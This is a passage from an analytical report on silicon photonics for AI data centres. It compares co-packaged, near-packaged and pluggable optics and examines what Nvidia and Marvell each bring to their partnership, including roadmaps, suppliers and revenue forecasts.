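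The remedy is to find bad engines before attaching them. Chen (2026), in *CPO ramp pushes silicon photonics testing upstream to catch defects early*, reports that manufacturers are moving tests to the wafer stage, when a defect costs least. Wang (2026), in *CPO testing faces hurdles from Insertion 1 to 4*, describes problems at each of the four test stages and expects testing of every part to become more common in 2027. In July 2026, TrendForce still listed optical engine yield among the possible limits on the market, along with silicon photonics and packaging capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

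### Cost

Co-packaged optics cost less to make than the transceivers they replace, but customers may not save money. Patel and colleagues compare two versions of an Nvidia switch with 115.2 terabits per second of capacity. The ordinary version needs 72 transceivers at about $1,000 each, or $72,000. The engines and lasers for the co-packaged version cost Nvidia an estimated $35,000 to $40,000. At a gross margin of 60 per cent, the customer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for them.

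In a scale-up network, one GPU's NVLink traffic needs 14.4 terabits per second of optics across both ends, an eighth of the switch's capacity. At these prices, that would cost roughly $9,000 per GPU with pluggable transceivers and $10,000 to $11,000 with co-packaged optics, or $4,400 to $5,000 for co-packaged optics without the margin. Patel and colleagues call pluggable optics prohibitively expensive for scale-up. By the same standard, co-packaged optics are affordable only if suppliers accept lower margins or volume production reduces the cost. Volume may well reduce it, since a scale-up network needs nine times the bandwidth per GPU of the scale-out networks they studied.

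Buyers also worry about losing bargaining power. Pluggable modules follow common standards, so a cloud company can make many suppliers compete for its business. With co-packaged optics, it has to buy the optics from whoever makes the switch or accelerator. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaging in the scale-out network lowers the total cost of a cluster by only 3 per cent, or by up to 7 per cent if it also removes a layer of switches. They expect larger benefits in scale-up, where the optics would make bigger domains possible rather than just replace other optics.

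### Near-packaged optics as a first step

Near-packaged optics avoid several of these problems. The manufacturer can test the engine and the accelerator separately, and a bad engine does not ruin a GPU. The engine sits in a socket, so a technician can replace it later. Cloud companies may also be able to buy engines from more than one supplier. However, the electrical path is longer than with co-packaging, which reduces the savings in power and chip-edge space.

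This is a reasonable trade for a buyer who needs optical scale-up links before co-packaged accelerators have a track record. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* that analysts expect NPO products to sell in volume until the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis regards them as an interim step towards co-packaging. Unsettled standards could slow the change, because the industry still uses the term NPO for several different designs. Patel and colleagues also warn against a related design that mounts the optical engine directly on the machine's main circuit board. They call it the "worst of both worlds" because it is nearly as complex as co-packaging but saves less power.

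Pluggable modules are improving as well. Arista (2026) and its partners are developing XPO, a liquid-cooled module intended for both scale-up and scale-out networks. It carries 12.8 terabits per second, more than a current GPU's entire NVLink traffic. Arista says in Techstrong TV's *The Optics Evolution with Arista* that liquid cooling makes optics fail five to eight times less often. If that holds in the field, cooled pluggables could match the fivefold reliability advantage that Meta measured for co-packaged switches and still be easy to replace. Without a DSP, they might also come close on power. Co-packaging would then have a much narrower advantage, mainly in the bandwidth it can bring out of the edge of a chip.

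## What Nvidia brings

Nvidia had its own silicon photonics well before it invested in Marvell. In March 2025 it announced two families of switches with co-packaged optics, and by November 2026 a cloud company was running AI workloads on them at scale. These switches all serve the scale-out network. Nvidia also plans to use light in the scale-up network, but that work is much less advanced.

### Photonic switches for the scale-out network

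In an ordinary data centre, the first switch is in the same rack as the servers, so copper can reach it. Nvidia explains that in large AI clusters, the first switch is at the end of a row of racks. Every link that leaves a rack then has to be optical, both from the network cards to the first switches and from those switches to others.

Nvidia (2025) announced Quantum-X Photonics switches for InfiniBand networks and Spectrum-X Photonics switches for Ethernet. The table combines their capacities with the engine and laser counts that Nvidia gave in a later technical description.

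| Switch | Capacity (terabits per second) | Ports at 800 gigabits per second | Switch chips | Optical engines | Laser modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-X Q3450 | 115.2 | 144 | 4 | 72 | 18 |
| Spectrum-X SN6810 | 102.4 | 128 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Spectrum-X SN6800 | 409.6 | 512 | 4 | 128 | 64 |

A large cluster needs few of these switches. In a two-layer network of Q3450s, half of the ports on each lower switch connect to GPUs and the other half to upper switches. With 144 lower switches and 72 upper ones, the network can connect 144 × 72 = 10,368 GPUs at full bandwidth. The total of 216 switches matches the figure for a 10,000-GPU cluster in *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. These switches contain 15,552 optical engines, or 1.5 per GPU, so a deployment of this size is a modest test of the factories that make the engines.

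Such a network uses co-packaged optics only at the switches. In a demonstration video, Nvidia connects a Quantum-X Photonics switch to GPU racks that still use pluggable modules, and it said at the launch that pluggable transceivers would continue alongside the new switches. Nvidia's clusters therefore still need the DSPs that Marvell makes for pluggable modules, though fewer of them.

### Micro-rings and TSMC's COUPE process

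Nvidia chose micro-ring modulators, the smallest of the three main types and the most sensitive to temperature. Because the rings are small, designers can place them in several rows and get more bandwidth from the same area. Nvidia says its work with TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has solved the rings' main manufacturing problems at production scale, including their sensitivity to heat. It gives no figures for yield or temperature drift, but switches are working at a customer's site, which is reasonable evidence that the rings can operate in the conditions inside a switch.

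Each engine in a Quantum-X switch sends and receives 1.6 terabits per second over eight lanes in each direction. It has eight fibres for sending, eight for receiving and two that bring in laser light. Since every lane has its own fibre, Nvidia is not yet using the rings to put several wavelengths in one fibre. The 72 engines in a Q3450 therefore need 1,296 fibre connections, which helps explain why fibre assembly is such a concern.

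TSMC makes the engines with a process called COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine). The process stacks an electronic chip on a photonic chip through hybrid bonding, which joins their copper contacts without solder. TrendForce reports that the photonic chip includes a micro-ring modulator for 200 gigabits per second. The connections between the two chips are only micrometres long, so the driver wastes little energy charging them. TSMC also forms tiny lenses on the wafer, which make the fibres quicker to align and allow larger alignment errors.

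A drawback of stacking the chips is that the electronic chip heats the photonic chip beneath it, according to Laser Focus World's *Advanced semiconductor packaging meets photonics*. The rings' heaters therefore have to compensate for this heat as well as the switch chip's.

In Nvidia's Quantum-X switches, three optical engines form a subassembly that plugs into a socket, and six of these subassemblies surround each switch chip. In Spectrum-X, Nvidia solders 32 larger engines, each running at 3.2 terabits per second, directly to the package. Soldering allows a denser design and suits automated production, but it makes a faulty engine much harder to replace.

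Many other companies contribute to Nvidia's first photonic switches. Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking* lists SPIL for chip packaging; Lumentum, Sumitomo and Coherent for laser modules; five suppliers of fibre and connectors; and Foxconn and Fabrinet for final assembly. It does not list Marvell. Nvidia describes the project as four years of work and says some of the collaborations date back to 2016.

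### Shipping dates and users

Nvidia originally expected to ship Quantum-X Photonics in late 2025 and Spectrum-X Photonics in 2026. Later in 2025, it moved Quantum-X to early 2026 and narrowed the Spectrum-X date to the second half of 2026. By late November 2026, Nvidia described Spectrum-X Photonics as in full production and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first adopters.

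The only large deployment that Nvidia has described in detail is Lambda's in Quebec. Rojas reports that photonic switches connect its GB300 NVL72 racks. Copper still connects the GPUs within each rack, so the deployment gives Nvidia experience with co-packaged optics in switches but not with optical NVLink.

Huxiu adds that hybrid bonding, yield and test equipment still limit how many co-packaged switches the industry can make, and that investors have lowered their expectations for large near-term deliveries.

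### Optical NVLink on the roadmap

Nvidia has so far increased NVLink bandwidth without optics. According to Nvidia, the current Rubin generation provides 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, double Blackwell's 1.8, and 260 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs. The Rubin rack still has about 5,000 copper cables, roughly as many as the Blackwell rack.

The likely explanation is that each pair of wires now carries data in both directions at once. In *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, SemiAnalysis' Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe this method for the next generation, Rubin Ultra, and expect each GPU to have the same bandwidth as in Rubin. Nvidia has therefore doubled the capacity of its copper without thicker cable bundles or faster lanes, but it cannot double it again this way.

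At its GTC conference in March 2026, two weeks before the Marvell deal, Nvidia explained how it would add optics to the scale-up network. The last three rows of the table are plans.

| System | GPUs | NVLink per GPU (terabytes per second, both directions) | Inside each rack | Between racks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | Copper | One rack only | Shipping since 2024 |
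| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.6 | Copper | One rack only | In production in 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | 3.6 (estimate) | Copper | One rack only | Plan for 2027; SemiAnalysis reports a delay to 2028, which Nvidia denies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 3.6 (estimate) | Copper | Optics | Plan for the Rubin Ultra generation; probably late or in small numbers, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | Not announced | Probably copper | Optics | Plan for 2028 |

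Nvidia will also sell Rubin Ultra in a 72-GPU rack that uses only copper. The NVL144 uses the denser Kyber rack. The NVL576 joins eight racks of 72 GPUs, and the NVL1152 joins eight Kyber racks. The name NVL576 can be confusing because Nvidia used it in 2025 for a single rack. Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the name then referred to 144 GPUs with four computing chips each.

The NVL576 has two layers of NVLink switches. Copper connects each GPU to the switches in its own rack, and optical links connect the racks through the other layer. The optics would therefore sit beside switches, where Nvidia already has experience, rather than beside GPUs.

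Nvidia has built a working prototype, Polyphe, with older GB200 chips. Patel and colleagues report that it uses pluggable optics, which they consider too expensive for a product of this kind. They expect Nvidia to use co-packaged optics in the NVL576 but to build that system only in test volumes, and to begin larger volumes with the NVL1152.

It is less clear whether optics will also replace the copper inside Feynman racks. Nvidia's technical blog mentions optical links only between racks, but Jensen Huang told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO". Patel and colleagues still expect copper inside the racks, mainly because optics have cost, reliability and manufacturing problems, though they warn that the plan could easily change.

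Nvidia's bandwidth target could be one reason to change how it connects the GPUs in a rack. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that Nvidia plans more than 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) per second for a Feynman rack. With 144 GPUs, that would be about 7 terabytes per second each, nearly twice the current figure. Patel and colleagues do not expect Nvidia to double the speed of its electrical lanes again in time for Feynman. If they are right, the rack would need either many more copper pairs or optical links to the GPUs themselves.

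Nvidia is also working on optics much closer to its computing chips. In October 2026 it showed a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer, which moves the optical engine from the package's base onto the interposer, the slice of silicon that carries the computing chips. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) reports that the design should increase the bandwidth available in a given space and reduce power use. Nvidia intends it for systems after 2028, so it is unlikely to be part of the first optical NVLink products.

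### Reported delays

On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. The cause was the rack's midplane, the circuit board that replaces its cables. The board has 78 layers, and the manufacturer makes it by pressing together three 26-layer boards, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese news report on the claims. Without the midplane, the rack would need more than 20,000 cables.

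SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a fallback design that would have used copper to connect two 72-GPU racks placed back to back, after large cloud companies objected to the unusual layout and the work of maintaining it. The optical NVL576 would probably also be late or limited to small numbers because of problems with co-packaged optics. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) concludes that this leaves Nvidia without a proven way to connect more than 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs.

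Nvidia denied the Kyber delay and said its roadmap had not changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). Huxiu reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in November that its co-packaged optics plans were also on schedule. Neither statement settles the matter, because a company can keep a product on its roadmap while expecting to ship very few at first. If SemiAnalysis is right, copper and optics are both proving difficult beyond 72 GPUs, and the trouble with copper lies in manufacturing a circuit board, not in signal reach.

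### Lumentum, Coherent and the supply of lasers

On 2 March 2026, four weeks before the Marvell deal, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, two American makers of lasers and other optical parts. Both agreements are nonexclusive, run for several years and include support for research and US manufacturing. Nvidia committed to buying several billion dollars' worth of products from Lumentum and received rights to some of its future capacity for advanced laser components (Nvidia, 2026). It made a similar commitment to Coherent, where its capacity rights also cover optical networking products (Nvidia, 2026).

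The Marvell announcement does not mention a guaranteed volume of parts, which suggests that Nvidia values Marvell more for its designs than for its supply, although an undisclosed supply agreement may exist.

Lasers are a bottleneck partly because they need indium phosphide and separate factories. TSMC can therefore make more photonic chips without adding to the supply of lasers. According to Optics.org's *Nvidia backs Lumentum and Coherent with $4BN cash investment* (2026), Lumentum plans to build a new factory to meet the expected demand.

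Nvidia's switches also need unusually powerful lasers, because each laser supplies four lanes and must produce at least four times as much light as it would for one. At the 14 milliwatts per lane in the link budget by Huang and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs, each laser would have to produce 56 milliwatts, plus enough to make up for any loss from splitting the beam.

Optical NVLink would greatly increase the number of lasers. In the network of 216 switches described above, each GPU accounts for three 800-gigabit-per-second ports, whose 12 sending lanes need three lasers. In an NVL576 with full bandwidth between racks, each GPU would account for 72 sending lanes at each end of the optical links, or 144 in total. Those would need 36 lasers, twelve times as many per GPU. A single NVL576 would need 20,736 lasers, compared with 31,104 for the 216 switches, which serve 10,368 GPUs. Nvidia could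 use fewer lasers by providing less bandwidth between racks, but that would slow some of the exchanges that the larger domain is meant to speed up.

Nvidia has a particular interest in Lumentum, the only laser maker among the four manufacturing partners it names for Spectrum-X Photonics. Marvell expects to complete its purchase of Lumentum in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. Marvell and Lumentum agreed on the purchase seven months after Nvidia invested in Marvell, so access to lasers does not explain the original partnership well.

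### What Nvidia might want from Marvell

Nvidia already designs photonic switches and has secured a supply of lasers, so it is not obvious what it needs from Marvell, and neither company has said.

Analogue chips have the clearest history, since Marvell already sells drivers and transimpedance amplifiers to Nvidia, and co-packaged optics still need both. But it is only an inference that Nvidia needs Marvell's designs for its co-packaged engines. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC first aimed COUPE at large chip developers such as Nvidia and AMD, which can afford to design more of the parts themselves.

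Nvidia may also want the electro-absorption modulators that Marvell acquired with Celestial AI. They tolerate heat better than Nvidia's ring modulators, which are unproven beside a GPU. Using them would be a sensible hedge for Nvidia, but this is speculative because neither company has mentioned modulators in connection with the partnership.

Marvell's experience with silicon photonics is a more plausible attraction. According to TrendForce, Marvell says it has shipped silicon photonics commercially for more than eight years, while Nvidia's first large deployment dates from November 2026. Nvidia may also be in a hurry. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* reports that Nvidia moved co-packaged optics for its GPUs forward from 2033 to 2028. Although the difference in experience is well documented, there is little documentation of what role it played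 in the deal.

A second source of optical engines would be useful to Nvidia, which names only TSMC for making them and only SPIL for packaging the switch chips with them. It has at least two suppliers each for lasers, fibres and final assembly. Marvell could reduce Nvidia's dependence on TSMC and SPIL if it used different factories, but if it also relied on TSMC, its engines would compete for the same capacity. No purchase commitment has been announced, which makes a second source less likely as a reason for the collaboration.

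Optics for customers' custom chips fit the rest of the partnership best. Under NVLink Fusion, Marvell will design XPUs that connect to Nvidia's network, and those chips will need compatible optical engines if their links become optical. TrendForce points out that Marvell had already shown a co-packaged design for connecting hundreds of custom accelerators across several racks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond NVLink Fusion*, likewise expects Marvell's optics to work directly with NVLink and Spectrum-X. Both are analysts' readings of the deal, not published terms.

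Other companies could also fill this role. Alchip and Ayar Labs have shown a COUPE-based optical engine for chip developers that cannot build their own. It provides up to 100 terabits per second for each accelerator. But Marvell already designs custom chips for large cloud companies, so it can plan the optics and the accelerator together.

XPUs may also not need their own optics for some years. On Nvidia's current roadmap, an XPU could connect to the switches in its rack over copper, as a GPU does, and optical engines beside those switches could carry its data to other racks. It would need its own optics only when Nvidia replaces the copper inside the rack with optical links, which is unlikely before Feynman.

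## What Marvell brings

Marvell makes or is developing parts for almost every stage of an optical link. Its established products are the electronics inside pluggable transceivers and, for links between data centres, complete modules. Its optics for scale-up networks are much newer, and Marvell does not expect meaningful revenue from them before its 2028 fiscal year, roughly calendar 2027.

| Part of the link | Marvell's product | Stage in 2026 |
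|---|---|---|
| Serialiser and deserialiser (SerDes) | Circuits inside its custom chips and switches | In production |
| Driver and transimpedance amplifier | Analogue chips for its own and other companies' optics | In production |
| Digital signal processor (DSP) | Chips for transceivers of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second | In production |
| Complete pluggable module | Modules for links between data centres | In production, with over 1 million shipped |
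| Optical engine | 6.4-terabit-per-second light engine | Customers are planning systems with it |
| Optical engine | Photonic Fabric chiplet, from Celestial AI | Marvell is preparing volume production |
| Switch at the far end | Scale-up switches | In development |

### Signal processors, drivers and amplifiers

Marvell became a major supplier of optical electronics by buying the American chip company Inphi in 2021. Marvell's DSPs for 1.6-terabit transceivers went into production in the second half of fiscal 2026. It had already demonstrated a 400-gigabit-per-second lane in April 2025, according to Benzinga's transcript of the May 2026 earnings call.

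Near-packaged and co-packaged optics do not need a DSP, so a general move to them would hurt one of Marvell's main optical products. Murphy told investors in August that pluggable modules would remain the primary format in scale-out networks, according to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026). Nvidia's products only partly fit that forecast, because its photonic switches already replace the pluggable module at one end of each scale-out link. Marvell has less to lose in the scale-up network, where most links are still copper and have no optical DSPs to replace.

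Drivers and transimpedance amplifiers are safer because every silicon photonic link needs them, whatever modulator it uses and wherever its optics are placed. In May, Murphy expected annualized sales of these chips to pass $1 billion within a few quarters. That is more than three times what Marvell then forecast for all its scale-up optics in fiscal 2028.

However, Nvidia might not be able to use the same chips in its co-packaged engines. Marvell makes its amplifiers and drivers in silicon-germanium, a material suited to fast analogue circuits. Nvidia's engines use an electronic chip that TSMC bonds directly to the photonic one, so Marvell would probably have to redesign its circuits for TSMC's process, though its expertise would carry over more easily.

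Marvell also earns money from copper. Three large US cloud companies have chosen its design for active electrical cables, and Murphy expected combined revenue from these cables and retimers to more than double in fiscal 2027. Marvell therefore depends less on a fast transition to optics than companies that sell only optics do, which makes its forecasts of one slightly more credible than theirs.

### Silicon photonics between data centres

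Marvell's longest experience with silicon photonics comes from pluggable modules that connect data centres to each other. These modules are coherent, meaning they vary the light's phase as well as its brightness. Each symbol can then carry more bits, and the receiver can correct much of the distortion that builds up over many kilometres of fibre.

The business brought in about $500 million in fiscal 2026, and its customers include the five largest US cloud companies. Murphy expected it to reach an annual rate of $1 billion during fiscal 2028, because operators are starting to spread single AI clusters over several sites. He cited projections that the links between such sites will need more than ten times the bandwidth of today's connections between data centres. Marvell planned to send customers samples of 1.6-terabit modules for these links in 2026. It also sells DSPs for simpler coherent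 links that cover 2 to 20 kilometres, and expects these to be used over shorter distances as lane speeds rise.

Murphy said that Marvell had shipped more than 1 million of these modules with its own silicon photonics over the past decade, and that four generations of the technology had accumulated more than 15 billion hours of field data. If both figures count the same modules, the average is about 15,000 hours per module, or about 20 months.

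Murphy called the reliability "world class" but gave no failure rate, and one can't be calculated from the number of hours alone. If the modules failed as often as Meta's pluggable transceivers, once every 550,000 hours, 15 billion hours would include about 27,000 failures. At the rate Meta measured for co-packaged ports, once every 2.6 million hours, there would be about 5,800. The 15 billion hours show that Marvell has seen how large numbers of silicon photonics parts age, but not that its parts last longer than other companies'.

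### The 6.4-terabit optical engine

Marvell used this experience to develop an optical engine for scale-up networks, which it calls a light engine. The current third-generation version carries 6.4 terabits per second, which takes 32 lanes in each direction at 200 gigabits per second per lane. The engine suits both near-packaged and co-packaged designs, and Murphy said several large customers were working with Marvell on it.

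In 2025 Marvell presented a design that places the optical engine beside a custom accelerator in the same package. Nvidia's shipping products have co-packaged optics only beside switches.

Marvell's engine has high bandwidth by current standards. A Rubin GPU sends 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, which would take nine of the 1.6-terabit engines in Nvidia's Quantum-X switches but only three of Marvell's. Using fewer engines means fewer parts to attach and align, but it also makes each failure worse, because the GPU would lose a third of its bandwidth rather than a ninth.

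### From pluggable modules to accelerator packages

Some of Marvell's experience applies directly to optics beside an accelerator. The company knows how to design photonic chips for volume production, couple lasers and fibres to them, test them and trace failures in the field. The waveguides and germanium detectors are also much the same as those in its existing products.

Coherent modules normally use Mach–Zehnder modulators, but the designs that bring optics closest to an accelerator mostly use micro-rings or electro-absorption modulators. Years of field data on Mach–Zehnder modulators are of little help in predicting how those two types age.

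A coherent module also has a powerful DSP, which can compensate for imperfect optics. A co-packaged engine has only simple analogue circuits, so its optical parts have to perform well without that correction. They also have to withstand the accelerator's changing heat, and a technician cannot simply unplug them if they fail.

Each engine also has many more parts that must work. A coherent transmitter typically has four modulators, while an engine with 32 lanes needs 32. If 99.9 per cent of modulators work, 99.6 per cent of coherent transmitters will have a full working set, compared with 96.8 per cent of engines. The other components in each lane would lower both figures.

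The volumes would also be much higher. Connecting one Rubin-class accelerator optically takes 28.8 terabits per second of optics, counting both ends of its links, which would require four and a half of Marvell's engines. A million engines would equip about 220,000 accelerators. A large cloud company could want that many accelerators in a year or two, while Marvell took about a decade to ship its million modules.

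The module business is good preparation for near-packaged engines, which a technician can replace and which sit further from the accelerator's heat. It is weaker evidence that Marvell can put optics inside an accelerator's package, a task for which Marvell relies heavily on a company it bought.

### Celestial AI and the Photonic Fabric

Marvell announced on 2 December 2025 that it would buy Celestial AI, an American start-up that had developed optical links specifically for scale-up networks. It completed the purchase in early 2026. The initial price was about $3.25 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash and 27.2 million Marvell shares then worth $2.25 billion.

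Celestial's former owners can receive up to 27.2 million more shares if the business meets revenue targets. They get a third of these shares if its cumulative revenue reaches $500 million by the end of fiscal 2029, and all of them if it exceeds $2 billion. Marvell expected at the time that Celestial's revenue would reach an annual rate of $500 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2028 and $1 billion a year later. If quarterly revenue rises steadily between those two points, the total by the end of fiscal 2029 would be roughly $960 million, about half of the higher target.

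Celestial's main product is the Photonic Fabric chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with an accelerator or a switch. It contains the electronics that prepare the signal, the electro-absorption modulators that encode it in light, and the detectors and amplifiers that recover incoming data. The accelerator passes data to the chiplet over a very short electrical path, and fibres carry the light to another chiplet in the switch's package.

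The first version carries 16 terabits per second. Marvell describes this as ten times the capacity of a 1.6-terabit port, which suggests the figure counts one direction. In that case, a single chiplet could carry all of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic. If the figure counts both directions, the GPU would need two chiplets. Marvell says a package can hold several.

Marvell argues that because the chiplet tolerates heat well, designers could stack the optics vertically with a processor that uses several kilowatts. Data could then pass directly between the processor and the optics instead of leaving through the processor's edge.

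That would leave more room at the crowded edge for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, so the accelerator could hold larger models or serve more users. Marvell says the technology allows vertical stacking but has not committed to it for the first chiplet.

Marvell also claims that the Photonic Fabric is more than twice as power-efficient as copper. Passive copper cable uses almost no power itself, so the comparison makes sense only if it includes the transmitters and receivers in the chips at each end, which need more power to send a signal through a long copper path. Marvell did not specify the length or speed of the copper link, so the claim is difficult to check.

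Celestial's Phil Winterbottom presented more useful measurements in 2025, which add up to 3.1 picojoules per bit for the electronics and laser together. At that rate, optics for the 72 GPUs of a Blackwell rack would use about 3.2 kilowatts, compared with 5.8 kilowatts at Nvidia's figure for its co-packaged optics. The comparison favours Celestial somewhat, because its figure came from test lanes of 56 gigabits per second and Nvidia's describes a product with faster lanes. It still suggests that many slower lanes could save a good deal of power.

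Marvell is now trying to reduce the electronics' share of that total of 2.4 picojoules per bit. Albertson (2026), in *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers*, describes a jump past intermediate chip generations to a 2-nanometre optical SerDes. If the newer process halved the electronics' energy use and left the laser's unchanged, the link would use 1.9 picojoules per bit.

### The unnamed customer

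Murphy said in May that a large cloud company, which he did not name, had already selected Celestial's technology for the scale-up network of its next generation of XPUs. Amazon is an obvious candidate, because Marvell helped develop its Trainium accelerators and Dave Brown, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, contributed a statement to the announcement of the purchase.

Brown wrote that optical interconnects would "play an important role" in AI infrastructure and praised Celestial's progress, but he did not say that Amazon would use its chiplets. Celestial was working with several cloud companies at the time, so the customer could be one of the others.

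The selection is nevertheless the best commercial evidence for the Photonic Fabric. A cloud company that plans an accelerator around a particular optical link takes a serious risk and has presumably examined data that Marvell has not published. But selection comes well before volume production. In May, Murphy said Marvell's engineering and operations teams were still working to bring the first chiplet into high-volume manufacturing.

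### Memory at the end of a fibre

Celestial's technology can also connect accelerators to memory outside their own packages. In October 2026 Marvell showed a 32-terabyte memory module of this kind. Several accelerators could share such a module, and an operator could add memory without buying more accelerators.

The most obvious use is storing the KV cache that a language model keeps for each conversation. At one million tokens per conversation, a 32-terabyte module could hold about 640 caches from GLM-5.3, at 46.5 gibibytes each, or about 6,900 from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

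Link speed limits how the accelerators can use this memory. A 16-terabit link delivers 2 terabytes per second, while a Blackwell GPU reads its own HBM at about 8. Fetching one of the GLM-5.3 caches through a single link would take about 25 milliseconds, which is fast enough to restore a conversation when its user sends another message. Rereading the whole cache through the link for every token would be slow, limiting the model to 40 tokens per second.

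Shared memory also weakens one reason for larger scale-up domains. Operators sometimes spread a model over more accelerators to get enough memory, and a shared memory module could let them use fewer. Marvell could sell optical links in either case.

### Plasmonics, micro-rings and manufacturing

Marvell's other recent optical purchase is further from use in scale-up networks. In May 2026 it announced it was acquiring Polariton, which develops plasmonic modulators. These devices squeeze light into a very narrow gap beside metal, where a voltage can act on it strongly over a short distance. The metal also absorbs some of the light, which uses part of the link budget.

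Murphy said that Polariton had demonstrated a modulator bandwidth above 1 terahertz, up to ten times that of current silicon photonics. A lane of 400 gigabits per second would need only about 106 gigahertz, so the electronics would set the limit. Marvell intends to use the technology first in links between data centres and in its shorter coherent links, at 3.2 terabits per second and above.

Marvell is also developing micro-ring modulators with TSMC for the COUPE process, which Nvidia already uses. Marvell completed demonstrations of the devices in 2025. Together with its Mach–Zehnder and electro-absorption designs, they give the company all three main types of modulator. It is also investing in links based on small surface-emitting lasers.

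In September 2026 Marvell reached an agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker with its own silicon photonics process. Optical engines made by GlobalFoundries could give Nvidia a source outside TSMC, though Nvidia and Marvell have announced no such plan. Marvell's proposed combination with Lumentum would add a major supply of lasers. Marvell presented it as a way to bring electrical and optical technologies together.

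This breadth is risky. Murphy said in August that customers were still considering both near-packaged and co-packaged designs and all three types of modulator, and that Marvell saw the choice as "an and, not an or". That may be right for several years. But if the industry then settles on one or two designs, Marvell will have spent heavily on technology it cannot sell in volume, while a company that backed the winning design could have put all its engineers on it.

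### Scale-up switches

An optical link in a scale-up network has an accelerator at one end and a switch at the other, and Marvell wants to supply both. In 2021 it bought Innovium, whose Teralynx chips switch Ethernet traffic in scale-out networks. In early 2026 it bought XConn, which makes switches for PCI Express, the standard that connects processors to other components inside a server. Some customers use PCI Express for their current scale-up networks, but Murphy expects them to abandon it soon because its switches have too few ports and too little bandwidth.

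Marvell is developing switches for UALink and for an Ethernet-based scale-up standard, both of which compete with NVLink. Murphy said that its 100-terabit Ethernet switch, designed for scale-out networks, could work in scale-up networks too.

Murphy says that customers want one supplier to take responsibility for the whole link, and that adding optics nearly doubles the potential revenue from each switch. Using a single supplier makes technical sense because a link without a DSP works only if the electronics at both ends suit the optics. But a customer that buys the switch, the optics and the accelerator design from Marvell would find it hard to change supplier.

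### Where Marvell and Nvidia overlap

Nvidia has little use for Marvell's micro-ring modulators. Both companies use TSMC's process, but Nvidia already has switches operating with ring modulators, while Marvell has reported only device demonstrations. Marvell's scale-up switches also duplicate Nvidia's, though most of them are for rival networks.

Nvidia's and Marvell's optical engines overlap less than they seem to. Nvidia designed its engines for its own switches and has not offered them for other companies' accelerators, while Marvell designed its light engine for many customers and for use on the circuit board as well as in the package. A cloud company that wants near-packaged optics for its own XPU could buy them from Marvell today, at least for development. Nvidia has announced nothing comparable.

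Marvell's analogue electronics, coherent modules and electro-absorption modulators overlap less with Nvidia's own work. But Nvidia already buys the electronics, and the coherent modules have little to do with scale-up. That leaves the electro-absorption modulators, which are the least proven of the three in volume production.

Marvell's relationships with cloud companies may be worth as much to Nvidia as any component. Murphy said in May that Marvell had custom chip projects with all the large US cloud companies.

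### Forecasts for scale-up optics

Marvell has raised its forecast for scale-up optics several times, but it has changed what the forecast covers along the way.

| Date | What the forecast covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Celestial | Annual rate of $500 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2028 and $1 billion a year later |
| Early 2026 | Celestial and XConn | About $250 million in fiscal 2028 |
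| May 2026 | All scale-up optics | More than double the earlier $150 million, which covered only Celestial |
| August 2026 | All scale-up optics | "Meaningfully" above May's figure of about $300 million |

Murphy gave the combined figure for the two purchases in the *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Celestial accounted for about $150 million of it, which leaves about $100 million for XConn.

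An annual rate of $500 million is $125 million a quarter, so Marvell expected most of Celestial's forecast $150 million in fiscal 2028 revenue to come in the last quarter, which ends in early 2028. If production starts one quarter late, most of that revenue moves into fiscal 2029.

On the August call, an analyst asked Murphy how Celestial was doing against its original targets. Murphy repeated the figure of about $150 million and attributed much of the faster growth to near-packaged optics, where Marvell sells its light engine as well as drivers and amplifiers for other companies' designs. The increases since May therefore do not show that Celestial is ahead of schedule. Customers seem to be adopting replaceable optics sooner than Marvell expected, which fits the view that near-packaged optics are a first step.

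At SemiAnalysis's estimated prices for co-packaged optics, $300 million would equip fewer than 30,000 accelerators with Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth. The number could be higher, because some of Marvell's revenue comes from components rather than complete engines, but it would still be a small start for an industry that installs millions of accelerators.

At its Investor Day on 6 October 2026, Marvell raised its company-wide revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 from $18 billion to about $20 billion and predicted $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031, according to 金融界's *Marvell上调2028财年营收预期至约200亿美元，预计2031财年营收700亿至900亿美元* (2026). Analysts had expected about $47 billion for fiscal 2031. To reach the new range, revenue would have to grow 52 to 65 per cent a year for the three years after fiscal 2028.

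Those targets are weak evidence for optical scale-up because they depend heavily on custom chips. In August, analysts discussed an agreement with Google that could bring Marvell up to $120 billion over about six years if it meets every milestone. Even $300 million in sales of scale-up optics would be only 1.5 per cent of the revenue Marvell forecasts for fiscal 2028.

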